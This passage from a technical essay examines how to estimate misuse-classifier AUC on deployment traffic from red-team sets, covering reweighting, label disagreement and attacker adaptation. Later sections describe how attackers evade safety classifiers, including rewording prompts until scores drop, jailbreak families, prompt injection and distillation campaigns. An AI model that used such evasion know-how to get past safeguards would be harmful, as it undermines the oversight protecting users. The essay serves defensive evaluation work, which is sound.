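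The other way is to drop the parts of traffic that the labelled set can't represent and report the AUC for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues warn that this also changes what the study estimates, unless the effect is the same in the kept and dropped parts. A classifier would have to rank misuse in the dropped traffic as accurately as in the rest, which is unlikely if developers trained it on the same kinds of message that fill the labelled set. The AUC for the remaining traffic can still be an honest result if the report names the population, such as "English conversations under 2,000 words", and gives its share of traffic. A rule such as "messages with a predicted probability below 0.99 of coming from traffic" also defines a population, but readers can't picture what it contains.

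With many covariates, trimming may leave little data. If a model can distinguish the two sources with 99.9% accuracy, the bound given earlier implies that at most 1% of the pooled messages have between a 10% and a 90% probability of coming from traffic.

### Rich and coarse covariates

The results of all these checks depend on the analyst's choice of covariates. If the covariate is the full text, the label barely depends on which set a message came from, but almost no message has a match in another set. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) looked for duplicates across 18 public datasets of malicious and benign prompts and found that about 10% of the prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset, all of them benign.

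If topic is the only covariate, every message has plenty of matches, but the covariate-shift assumption becomes hard to believe. For example, security messages may be mostly attacks in a labelled set but mostly homework and system administration in traffic. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same trade-off in observational studies of cause and effect.

Adding covariates can sharply increase the number of messages required, because divergence accumulates. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the total divergence is a sum with one term for each covariate, measuring how much that covariate helps to distinguish the groups beyond the covariates already included. No term is negative, so adding a covariate never reduces the total. If each covariate contributes 1 nat, ten covariates require about 22,000 messages and twenty require about 485 million.

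Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove the corresponding result that, in large samples, adding a covariate can never increase the effective sample size. In their example with *d* independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean that differs between the two sets by λ standard deviations, the effective share of the sample is exp(−*d*λ²). The table uses λ = 0.2, a difference that would be hard to see in any single feature.

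| Number of features | Effective share | Effective size of a set of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 3,352 |
| 50 | 14% | 677 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 92 |
| 200 | 0.03% | 2 |

Text embeddings have hundreds of features or more, but these are correlated, so the real loss is smaller than the table implies if the sets differ in the same way on many of them.

One compromise is to keep the covariates that help predict the label or the score and drop those that only reveal where a message came from. If red-teamers always end a prompt with a full stop and users often don't, matching on punctuation will greatly reduce the overlap for no benefit. Maia Polo and Vicente tested this idea on ten standard datasets, most of them padded with noise to 32 features, after creating shifts that cut the effective sample size below 1%. Selecting the features that predicted the outcome before estimating the weights raised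 the effective sample size and lowered the error of the trained models. It often did better than using the true weights with all the features. The test favoured feature selection, because many of the dropped features were irrelevant by construction. They caution that the covariate-shift assumption may no longer hold after features are dropped.

In text, features that identify a prompt's source are harder to separate from those that show whether it is malicious. Fomin trained probes on a language model's activations to detect malicious prompts, then removed the 16 directions that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02 points. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on a set of attacks hidden in emails to a loss of 34 points on a set hidden in tool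 results. If the removed directions had carried only irrelevant formatting, overall accuracy should have stayed the same or improved. Some of the information that identifies a prompt's source evidently also helps show whether it is malicious, so an analyst can't safely drop all of it.

### Evidence from public datasets

Fomin's main experiment measured how much a detector's performance depends on being trained on data from the same source as the test data. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, including direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool results. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17. In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. For comparison, Fomin trained the probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out,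 repeated this for each dataset, and pooled the scores.

| Language model supplying the activations | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, each dataset left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same sources, so that test didn't reveal the problem. A second model could identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising the dataset is often enough to get the label right. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both, so dataset recognition isn't the whole explanation.

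The pooled AUC probably overstates the damage somewhat. It compares scores from 17 separately trained probes rather than from a single deployed classifier, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

The results for individual datasets are more useful for choosing covariates. AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of direct harmful requests. When each was left out of training in turn, the Llama probe caught 91% of the AdvBench prompts and 43% of the HarmBench prompts. Among sets of hidden instructions, accuracy ranged from 63% to 99%. An analyst who matched on attack category would treat prompts within each category as interchangeable. If AdvBench stood in for HarmBench-like traffic, the estimated detection rate would be about twice the true one. These differences also depend on the classifier. The Llama probe caught 99% of one set of attacks hidden in tool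 results, while the smaller Qwen probe caught none of them. Covariates that are detailed enough for one classifier may therefore be too coarse for another.

Fomin also tried to close the gap by reweighting the training data, either to give small datasets more influence or to balance the attack categories. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points. This result doesn't test the estimators described earlier, because the weights changed how the probe learned and weren't chosen to match the held-out dataset. Fomin didn't run the direct test, which would keep one classifier fixed, reweight 16 datasets to resemble the seventeenth, and compare the estimated AUC with the real one.

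None of the 18 datasets is deployment traffic, and Fomin notes that the drop from leaving a dataset out could be larger or smaller than the drop in deployment. The closest evidence from deployment comes from Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe, which lost far more accuracy on deployment and vendor traces when it was trained only on data from a red-teaming campaign.

Kaur's comparison, described earlier, does include real users' prompts, which were far from AdvBench and HarmBench. But it measures average similarity, which can't be converted into weights or an effective sample size, so it doesn't show how many labelled messages a reweighted estimate would need. Kaur also found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real prompts, so pooling them doesn't ensure that each covers the real use that the other misses.

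Developers can try to make test prompts more realistic by rewriting them. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a probe to judge whether prompts looked like tests or like deployment. The probe classed 14.8% of the original test prompts as deployment-like. Random rewriting barely changed that share (15.1%). Rewriting designed to raise the share brought it to 26.4%, so most of the prompts still looked like tests. Rewriting can also remove the details that made a prompt harmful, so evaluators would have to relabel the new versions.

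The distance between red-team attacks and the attacks in traffic matters most for the AUC, and it is still unknown. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would settle the question, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

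## Does the same kind of message carry the same label in both sets?

Reweighting can give the wrong AUC even when the labelled set contains every kind of message found in traffic, because it also assumes that messages of the same kind are equally likely to be misuse in both sets (the covariate-shift assumption). That assumption is false for almost any red-team set, because red-team sets are enriched with misuse. For example, if half the labelled messages are misuse but only 0.1% of traffic is, a message about network security is far more likely to be misuse in the labelled set than in traffic.

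These sets are enriched in misuse because developers collect attacks and harmless messages from different sources and so choose the share of each, as researchers do with sick and healthy people in a case-control study. Kramár and colleagues kept the two in separate collections and also deliberately varied the benign prompts, using short prompts unrelated to coding to set thresholds and only coding prompts in the final test. The share of misuse also depends on what counts as one item. In the test set of Alfano and colleagues, 45% of the traces are harmful but only 21% of the separately scored pieces are, because one harmful piece makes a whole trace harmful.

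### How matching the pooled set creates an error

In an illustrative example, messages come in two kinds, A and B. The mix of A and B within each class is the same in both sets. Only the share of misuse differs, at 50% of the labelled set and 0.1% of traffic.

| Kind | Share of misuse | Share of benign messages | Chance of misuse, labelled set | Chance of misuse, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 25% | 0.03% |
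| B | 70% | 10% | 87.5% | 0.7% |

The classifier's AUC depends on which kinds meet.

| | Benign A | Benign B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse A | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Misuse B | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The AUC in traffic is the average of these four figures, weighted by how often each pairing occurs:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.898.

The unweighted AUC from the labelled set is also 0.898, because the mix within each class is the same in both sets. This is pure label shift, which Tasche notes doesn't change the AUC.

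Suppose an analyst reweights the labelled set to match traffic. Kind A makes up 60% of the labelled set and 89.94% of traffic, so each A message gets a weight of about 1.50. Kind B makes up 40% of the labelled set and 10.06% of traffic, so each B message gets a weight of about 0.25.

| | Misuse, A/B | Benign, A/B | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 30/70 | 90/10 | 0.898 |
| Labelled set, unweighted | 30/70 | 90/10 | 0.898 |
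| Labelled set, matched to traffic | 72/28 | 98/2 | 0.934 |

The unweighted estimate was right, and the reweighting created the error. Traffic is almost all benign, so matching the pooled labelled set to traffic gives it the mix of kinds found among benign messages. The labelled set has too few A messages for that mix only because half of it is misuse. The analyst makes up the shortfall by weighting every A message, whether benign or misuse, six times as heavily as every B message. The weighted misuse then has a mix much closer to benign traffic's than real misuse has. The benign messages already had the right mix, so the weighting gives them too large a share of A.

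A formula shows which messages gain and lose. Let *p*₁(*v*) and *p*₀(*v*) be the shares of kind *v* among misuse and among benign messages. When half the labelled set is misuse and almost none of traffic is, the weight is approximately

*w*(*v*) ≈ 2*p*₀(*v*) ÷ {*p*₀(*v*) + *p*₁(*v*)}.

Reweighting the pooled set to match deployment traffic gives a weight of 2 to a kind of message that only benign users send, and a weight near zero to a kind that only attackers send. The most distinctive misuse therefore almost disappears from the reweighted set.

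The error can raise or lower the AUC. Here it raises the AUC because the classifier ranks A misuse above 94% of benign traffic and B misuse above only 88%. In the earlier example with security messages, the correction lowered the AUC if the classifier did worse on other topics. Detailed covariates probably make an underestimate more likely, because the misuse that most resembles ordinary messages tends to get low scores.

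An easy check is to compute the share of the total weight that falls on misuse messages. Under the covariate-shift assumption, this share estimates the misuse rate in traffic. In this example it is 31%, which is implausibly high and suggests a problem.

The published estimators don't handle this situation. Liu and colleagues assume that selection into the labelled set depends only on the covariates, and leave case-control sampling to future work. Shi and colleagues allow human and AI labels to come from sources with different mixes of cases, but still assume that cases with the same covariates are equally likely to be positive in the human-labelled source and in the target.

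### Weighting within each class

The target θ compares a random misuse message with a random benign one, so an analyst can correct the two classes separately:

θ̂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ*h*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ,

where *i* runs over the labelled misuse messages, *j* runs over the labelled benign ones, and

*a*(*v*) = *p*(*v* | *y* = 1, traffic) ÷ *p*(*v* | *y* = 1, labelled set),
*b*(*v*) = *p*(*v* | *y* = 0, traffic) ÷ *p*(*v* | *y* = 0, labelled set).

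This estimator requires the score condition and overlap within each class. It doesn't assume covariate shift or use the misuse rate.

The benign weights are easy to estimate by comparing the labelled benign messages with traffic as a whole. In the example, these weights change the benign mix from 90/10 to 89.94/10.06, which leaves the AUC at 0.898.

The misuse weights are the hard part, because estimating them requires knowing what misuse in traffic looks like. A labelled random sample of traffic would show this, and even a sample too small to estimate the AUC directly may be large enough to estimate a few shares. Confirmed abuse cases are another, though biased, source.

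Public data offer a rough third source. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends adjusting their results for how common each type of harm is in real use. It illustrates this with four harm categories from the AIR 2024 benchmark, using each category's share of real queries in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The last two columns below are calculated here from the paper's figures, for a labelled set with equal numbers of misuse messages in each category.

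| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Share of the four combined | Misuse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 86% | 3.4 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 11% | 0.46 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 2% | 0.08 |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.7% | 0.03 |

A message about sexual content would get more than a hundred times the weight of one about self-harm, and the effective sample size would fall to a third of the number of misuse messages. The result would describe the average misuse message on a public chat service. It would be little use for a classifier meant to detect cyberattacks or weapons, neither of which is among the four categories.

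An analyst who knows nothing about the mix of misuse can still report a range, which in the example runs from 0.88 (all B misuse) to 0.94 (all A misuse).

### Letting topic and label shift together

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* tries to infer the mix of misuse from unlabelled traffic. The method separates group features, such as topic, from the other covariates. It assumes that among messages with the same group features and label, the other covariates have the same distribution in both sets. The share of misuse can then differ between the sets by a different factor for each topic, which neither covariate shift nor label shift allows.

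The paper models the difference by exponential tilting, which multiplies the labelled set's distribution by an exponential factor:

*p*(*v*, *y* | traffic) = exp(α*ᵧ* + β*ᵧ*·*v*₁) · *p*(*v*, *y* | labelled set).

Misuse messages have parameters α₁ and β₁, and benign messages have α₀ and β₀. If both βs are zero, the two sets differ only by label shift. If α₁ = α₀ and β₁ = β₀, the factor doesn't depend on the label, so the sets differ only by covariate shift.

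Estimation takes two steps. The analyst first fits a model on the labelled set for *g*(*v*), the chance that a message with covariates *v* is misuse there. Adding up the two labels gives the distribution of covariates that traffic should have:

*p*(*v* | traffic) = [exp(α₀ + β₀·*v*₁){1 − *g*(*v*)} + exp(α₁ + β₁·*v*₁)*g*(*v*)] · *p*(*v* | labelled set).

The analyst then chooses the parameters that make this formula best fit the observed traffic. The answer is unique only if *g* lies strictly between 0 and 1 and varies with *v*₂ within enough of the groups.

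The share of misuse on a topic can be calculated from unlabelled messages. Suppose that in both sets, 80% of misuse messages and 10% of benign ones on a topic name a specific target. If 10.7% of the traffic on that topic names a target, then 1% of it must be misuse, because 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 80% = 10.7%. Repeating this calculation for each topic gives the mix of misuse across topics.

The paper's main test with real images uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. In the 4,795 labelled images, 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background. In the 6,993 target images, the backgrounds are balanced, so a classifier that relies on them will do badly. The researchers used each method to train a classifier and estimate its AUC on the target images, then computed the actual AUC from the hidden labels.

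| Method | Estimated AUC | Actual AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.885 to 0.967 |
| Classifier trained with the tilting weights | 0.847 | 0.925 | 0.839 to 0.959 |
| No adjustment | 0.932 | 0.786 | 0.929 to 0.972 |

The unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.146, and its narrow interval didn't reflect that error. The tilting estimate was too low by 0.033. The test doesn't compare tilting with matching on covariates alone, because the matching method used the weights from tilting.

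It also provides little evidence about rare misuse, since 22% of the target images were waterbirds. A misuse rate of 0.1% would raise the share of messages that name a target from 10% to only 10.07%. With 5,000 labelled benign messages on the topic, the standard error of the 10% figure is about 0.4 percentage points, six times the difference the method has to detect, so the estimated mix of misuse would be mostly noise at such rates. A slight change in how benign users write would also be indistinguishable from misuse.

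### Different policies and different raters

Even without enrichment, the same message can have different labels in the two sets because different people labelled it or applied different rules. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, measured both effects at Cisco. They had one language model label 392 conversations from the HarmBench benchmark under six definitions of each category, including four published by other organisations. For hate speech, labels from any two sources differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, a category that includes offences from piracy to drug manufacture, labels under different definitions differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000.

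A gap of that size can change the AUC substantially. Suppose requests for pirated films make up 20% of a labelled set's misuse and outscore 60% of benign traffic, while the other misuse outscores 95%. The AUC is then 0.88, but it is about 0.95 for an operator whose policy doesn't count piracy as misuse. Weighting by topic or language doesn't reliably correct this, but relabelling the set under the operator's own policy does, and a set of a few thousand messages is small enough to relabel.

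Annotators who follow the same policy can still label the same message differently. When three people applied the same detailed policy to the HarmBench conversations, they disagreed on non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000, compared with 84 for three language models. In about 100 cases, such as a request to download a copyrighted film for free, three of the study's four annotators didn't flag the message, although the policy lists piracy.

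On WildChat, disagreement was much rarer but still high relative to the amount of misuse. Berlin and Swanda weighted their sample to a harassment rate of 8.8 per 1,000, the rate in Cisco's production traffic. With a one-paragraph definition, two leading models disagreed about harassing intent in 24 conversations per 1,000, nearly three times the number of harassing conversations. With the full document, which is more than 300 lines long, they disagreed in 1 per 1,000. This is strong evidence for writing detailed policies, though two models can agree and both be wrong.

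Disagreement about labels tends to concentrate on the messages that matter most to the AUC. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated evaluators on 1,040 replies that two Llama models had given to attacks. All eight agreed on 89% of the replies, and they judged nearly all of those harmless. But of the 122 replies that at least one evaluator counted as a successful attack, all eight agreed on only 10.

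The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable under one evaluator and Llama-3 under another, while human labels showed little difference between them. Some of these gaps came from different definitions of harm. For example, one evaluator has no category for misinformation. Other gaps came from errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point, not ground truth.

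Other comparisons find similar levels of disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models disagreed on the safety labels of 10% to 20% of samples in BeaverTails, a public moderation dataset. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports only moderate to substantial agreement among three automated safety judges, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.47 and 0.66. It also found that the judges' results generally showed the same trends when averaged over many samples.

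The studies show how far apart the labels could be when an outside group labelled the red-team set and the operator's policy defines misuse in traffic. They don't prove that the labels differ between a particular labelled set and its traffic. If the same raters would have made the same judgements in both, the covariate-shift assumption can hold even if they disagree with one another, although their mistakes would still distort the AUC.

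### A label on the prompt or on the exchange

Many benchmarks label the prompt, while an operator may care whether the whole exchange was harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open language models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the resulting exchanges were harmful, mostly because the models answered safely. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of exchanges. The prompt labels also differ in meaning between sources, since "malicious" means a harmful instruction in one and an attempt to override the model's instructions in two others.

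The share of harmful replies also varied by model, from 1.5% for a Qwen model to 6.2% for a Gemma model on the same prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. If misuse means a harmful exchange, labels collected with one model don't carry over to another, even for identical prompts. The operator would have to run the red-team prompts through its own model and label the new replies.

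### Purpose and context

Even matching on a message's full text fails if the label depends on something outside the text. An administrator and an intruder can send the same request to scan a server for weaknesses. Most copies of that request in a red-team set come from attacks, while most in traffic come from routine maintenance.

A single message from a multi-step attack may show little sign of misuse. *AgentHazard* (2026) contains harmful tasks for computer-using agents, broken into steps that each look harmless. The safety classifiers it tested flagged less than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone, and the best flagged 27% when given all the steps. If an evaluator labels every step of such a task as misuse, the labelled set will count ordinary-looking messages as misuse, while similar messages in traffic are almost always benign. Labelling whole conversations reduces this problem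 if the classifier's score and the covariates also describe whole conversations.

Berlin and Swanda give each whole conversation two labels, one for intent and one for content. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows harassing intent even if the model refuses. Asking for a summary of an abusive forum thread shows no such intent, although the summary may contain abuse. A benchmark labelled by intent and an operator that blocks by content would disagree on both conversations, and readers could not tell why from a single "harassment" label.

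Raters often can't tell what a sender intended. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to infer the intent behind 1,275 prompts from the public dataset WildGuardMix and to judge whether each prompt was harmful. The new labels matched the original ones on 72% of prompts, and most of the disagreement was on adversarial prompts. Where several people had labelled the same prompt, their kappa was 0.55. The researchers chose prompts that were difficult for a classifier, so agreement on ordinary traffic should be higher, but a classifier's ranking is also most likely to be wrong on difficult prompts.

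An evaluator can define misuse by what a reader could conclude from the text or by what the sender intended. The first makes the covariate-shift assumption more believable, because raters can apply it the same way to both sets, but it counts attacks that look innocent as benign. The second is closer to what an operator wants to prevent, but only the red team's intentions are known. If the evaluator labels red-team messages by intent and traffic by appearance, the same text will sometimes get different labels.

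### Imitated misuse

A red-teamer who asks how to break into a company's network doesn't intend to do it. The whole red-team set would be benign if evaluators labelled messages by the writer's real purpose, so they label them by the purpose the writer is imitating. Often they label a message as misuse just because it came from a red-team exercise, whether or not the operator's policy would count it as misuse.

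Red-teamers' instructions also affect what they write. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions name one risk and define each type of harm within it, while others never define harm. Without a definition, participants are more likely to submit borderline messages, and labelling every submission as misuse would inflate the misuse rate on the topics of those messages.

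Feffer and colleagues simulated 22,500 attacks, using language models as the attackers and varying only their instructions. Instructions that gave examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, while explicit definitions of the harm were associated with fewer. The wording of the instructions can therefore change the misuse rate within a topic if an evaluator counts only successful attacks as misuse. The effect may differ for human red-teamers.

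Imitation can break the score condition too. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse blatant, self-incriminating wording that real bad actors rarely use. Suppose a classifier ranks blatant requests above 99% of benign traffic and subtler ones above 80%. If 60% of the labelled misuse on a topic is blatant but only 10% of the misuse in traffic is, the AUC for that topic is 0.91 on the labelled set and 0.82 on traffic. Weighting by topic doesn't correct this error. An analyst could add a measure of blatant wording to the covariates and weight within the misuse class, but would need enough confirmed misuse from traffic to estimate how common such wording is there.

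## Which kinds of adaptation does the covariate-shift assumption survive?

The covariate-shift assumption holds under some kinds of adaptation, but the AUC estimate can still be wrong. An attacker who rewords a request, for example, may break the score condition while leaving the assumption intact. The remedy depends on which condition fails, so the table sorts adaptations by what people do.

| What people do | What fails | Remedy |
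|---|---|---|
| Attackers move between kinds of message already in the labelled set | Nothing, if the kind settles the label; otherwise the covariate-shift assumption | Fresh weights |
| Attackers send kinds of message that the set lacks | Overlap | New labelled examples |
| Attackers make harmful messages match benign ones on the measured covariates | The covariate-shift assumption | Labels from traffic, or better covariates |
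| Attackers find wording, within a kind, that scores lower | The score condition | Scores on fresh attacks |
| Attackers spread a request over several messages | The choice of unit | Labels and scores for larger units |
| Benign users reword their messages or leave | The covariate-shift assumption or the score condition, on the benign side | Unlabelled traffic as the benign class |

Evidence of adaptation in deployment comes mainly from companies' threat reports. The longest, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical, so they are good evidence that an adaptation happens, but not of how often.

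### Moving between kinds already in the set

Suppose misuse comes in two forms that no benign user ever sends, such as two families of jailbreak template. The classifier ranks form A above 95% of benign traffic and form B above 75%. Attackers notice that B gets through more often, and its share of misuse rises from 20% to 70%. The AUC falls from 0.91 to 0.81. A message in either form is still certain to be misuse, so the covariate-shift assumption holds, and reweighting the labelled sets to match the new traffic gives the correct AUC of 0.81. The change is also easy to see, because at a misuse rate of 0.1%, ten million messages contain 2,000 in form B before the change and 7,000 after it.

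The result is different if benign users send form B too. If B is role-play and makes up 5% of benign traffic, the same move raises the share of role-play messages that are misuse from 0.4% to 1.4%, so the covariate-shift assumption fails. Role-play's share of all traffic grows by only 0.05 percentage points. Weighting within the misuse class would still give the right AUC, but only if the analyst knew the new mix of misuse.

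Some field evidence suggests that attackers mostly reuse known methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes actors who added AI to their existing workflows, and the company found no new tactics in the cyber operations it disrupted. Anthropic analysed 13,873 observations of malicious activity and could place all of them in an existing taxonomy of attacker behaviour. However, the taxonomy had no category for the behaviours that set the highest-risk actors apart. An analyst who used it as the covariates would find full overlap but still treat the most dangerous actors' messages as interchangeable with everyone else's.

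Attackers also move between models. Anthropic reports that staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when its safeguards degraded the attempt, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation. If all kinds of attacker leave a well-guarded model at the same rate, this is label shift and the AUC stays the same. If the most skilled leave first, the AUC on that model's traffic may rise while they continue their attacks on other models. An operator that runs several models therefore needs separate weights for each.

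### Kinds that the set lacks

Since its previous threat report, in November 2025, Anthropic has found actors using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, including guided rockets and armed drones. It describes this as a new category of misuse and has since launched classifiers for explosives and weapons development. A red-team set built around the categories known in November 2025 might well have contained no rocket-guidance code, and reweighting could not have made up for the missing examples.

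New methods of attack cause the same problem as new subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded in its November 2025 update that attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models. According to developers' figures cited in the report, attackers given ten tries could still succeed about half the time with prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to get around safeguards.

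The weights may not reveal that overlap has failed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, computed density-ratio weights for four safety classifiers from their embeddings of old and new messages. For three of them, the model that predicted each message's source separated the two sets perfectly and gave all 300 old messages weights close to zero. Leong clipped the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so all 300 became exactly 0.1. These equal weights gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which looks ideal, even though the old messages resembled none of the new ones.

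Some of this separation was an artefact of the embeddings having more dimensions than there were messages. When Leong split one set of messages at random, so there was no shift, 30% of the weights for one classifier still fell to the minimum, but none did after the embeddings were compressed to 8 dimensions. In the real comparison, compressing them to 32 dimensions reduced the effective sample size for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, from 300 to about 20, which is more accurate.

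Leong used the weights to adjust sets of plausible labels, not to estimate an AUC. With compression, the share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But the old messages were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the improvement doesn't show that the weights corrected a covariate shift.

### Harmful messages that look ordinary

The covariate-shift assumption fails most directly when attackers send messages that match benign ones on every measured feature. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to run over 4,700 fake personas. In two weeks, the personas sent about 2.4 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people. The apps charged these people to keep chatting. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges.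 An analyst matching on topic, language and length would group these messages with harmless role-play. One operator that large could change the misuse rate for that group within days.

Other cases show the same overlap between harmful and harmless requests. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods asked for price quotes and tender documents that seemed mundane individually. OpenAI places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or modify code could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Some of this overlap would exist without a classifier, because fraudsters need translations too. It counts as adaptation only when attackers make their requests look innocent to avoid detection, as the weapons developers did when they hid what their software was for.

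More informative covariates can help, but they may be missing from the labelled set. After reviewing five cases of dual-use biology, Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work and that access decisions will need information about accounts and institutions. A request from a military virology institute may deserve a different label from the same request by a vaccine company. But red-teamers usually write from test accounts with no institutional affiliation. Adding the institution to the covariates would therefore make the covariate-shift assumption more believable but eliminate the overlap between the labelled set and deployment traffic.

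*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why reweighting can't correct for a change in the relation between messages and labels. The paper tests a system that sorts users' queries by intent and abstains when its confidence is low, with a target precision (the share of its answers that are correct) of at least 90%. The researchers first changed only how common each type of query was. When queries outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true ratios raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. With estimated ratios, precision was 86.7% and the system answered 68.7% of queries.

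Next they left the queries alone and turned some of the confident, correct answers into errors. Because the query distribution had not changed, the true density ratio was 1 everywhere, and reweighting by it could not correct for the new errors. Only recalibrating on new labels helped. With 5% of the answers changed, it brought precision back to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half the queries. With 10% changed, the system could not certify any answers at the target precision.

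The queries were routine requests to an assistant, and the researchers created both shifts artificially. The conclusion about density ratios doesn't depend on those details because it follows from the definition of the weights. Real attackers change the distribution of messages a little when they imitate benign users, but at a misuse rate of 0.1% they can change the share of any kind of message by at most 0.1 percentage points.

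### Wording that lowers the score

An attacker can also keep a message's topic, language and length unchanged and search for wording that the classifier scores lower. The covariate-shift assumption and overlap can then both hold while the score condition fails.

In the earlier example with two normal distributions, suppose misuse is 0.1% of traffic and the labelled set matches traffic at launch. Attackers then reword their messages until their mean score falls from 2 to 1, but the weights reflect little of this change.

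| | At launch | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| True AUC | 0.921 | 0.760 |
| Reweighted AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Misuse caught at a threshold of 3.09 | 14% | 2% |
| Messages flagged per million | 1,137 | 1,017 |

The covariates haven't changed, so the weights don't change, and the labelled misuse keeps its old scores. Adding the score to the covariates barely helps, because 99.9% of messages are benign and keep their scores, so the share of all traffic below any given score changes by less than 0.04 percentage points. With the score included, the covariate-shift assumption fails instead of the score condition, because a message that scores 0 is now about 4.5 times as likely to be misuse as before, and one that scores 3 is less than a quarter as likely. A label model that was exactly right at launch would still estimate the AUC at about 0.92.

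The number of flags is a better signal, since misuse is concentrated among high scores. It falls by about 11%, which an operator with several million messages could detect. But the same fall would occur if 87% of attackers gave up and the rest changed nothing, in which case the AUC would still be 0.921. It would also occur if benign users triggered 12% fewer false alarms.

Attackers do search for what works and then reuse it. Anthropic describes an AI developer that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model. The developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, and the developer built a larger campaign on the techniques that succeeded. The developer wanted Claude's reasoning rather than help with a harmful task, but the same procedure would work against a misuse classifier. A labelled set drawn from the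 test would then contain mostly failed techniques, and the later traffic would use the ones that succeeded.

Outside AI services, attackers can automate the search for ways to evade detection. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. OpenAI reports that a scam network did something cruder, removing the em dashes that people had come to see as a sign of AI-written text.

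How easily rewording works depends on what the attacker can see. Leong tested a small classifier he trained to recognise harmful prompts. An automated search that used the classifier's internal calculations got 47 of 100 harmful prompts below its threshold. When a language model instead paraphrased prompts for 20 rounds, with only the score as feedback, it succeeded on 1 of 30. Users of a hosted service normally can't see the internal calculations or the score, which favours the defender, although 20 rounds is few for a determined attacker.

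A second classifier can detect some of this rewording. Leong found that Llama Guard disagreed strongly with the target classifier on 37 of the 49 attacked prompts that ended below the threshold, but on only 6 of 49 when he added random text of the same length. An analyst could therefore add the disagreement between two classifiers to the covariates, if the labelled set contains enough messages on which they disagree. In a different test, an attacker with access to two related models got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that they had initially flagged.

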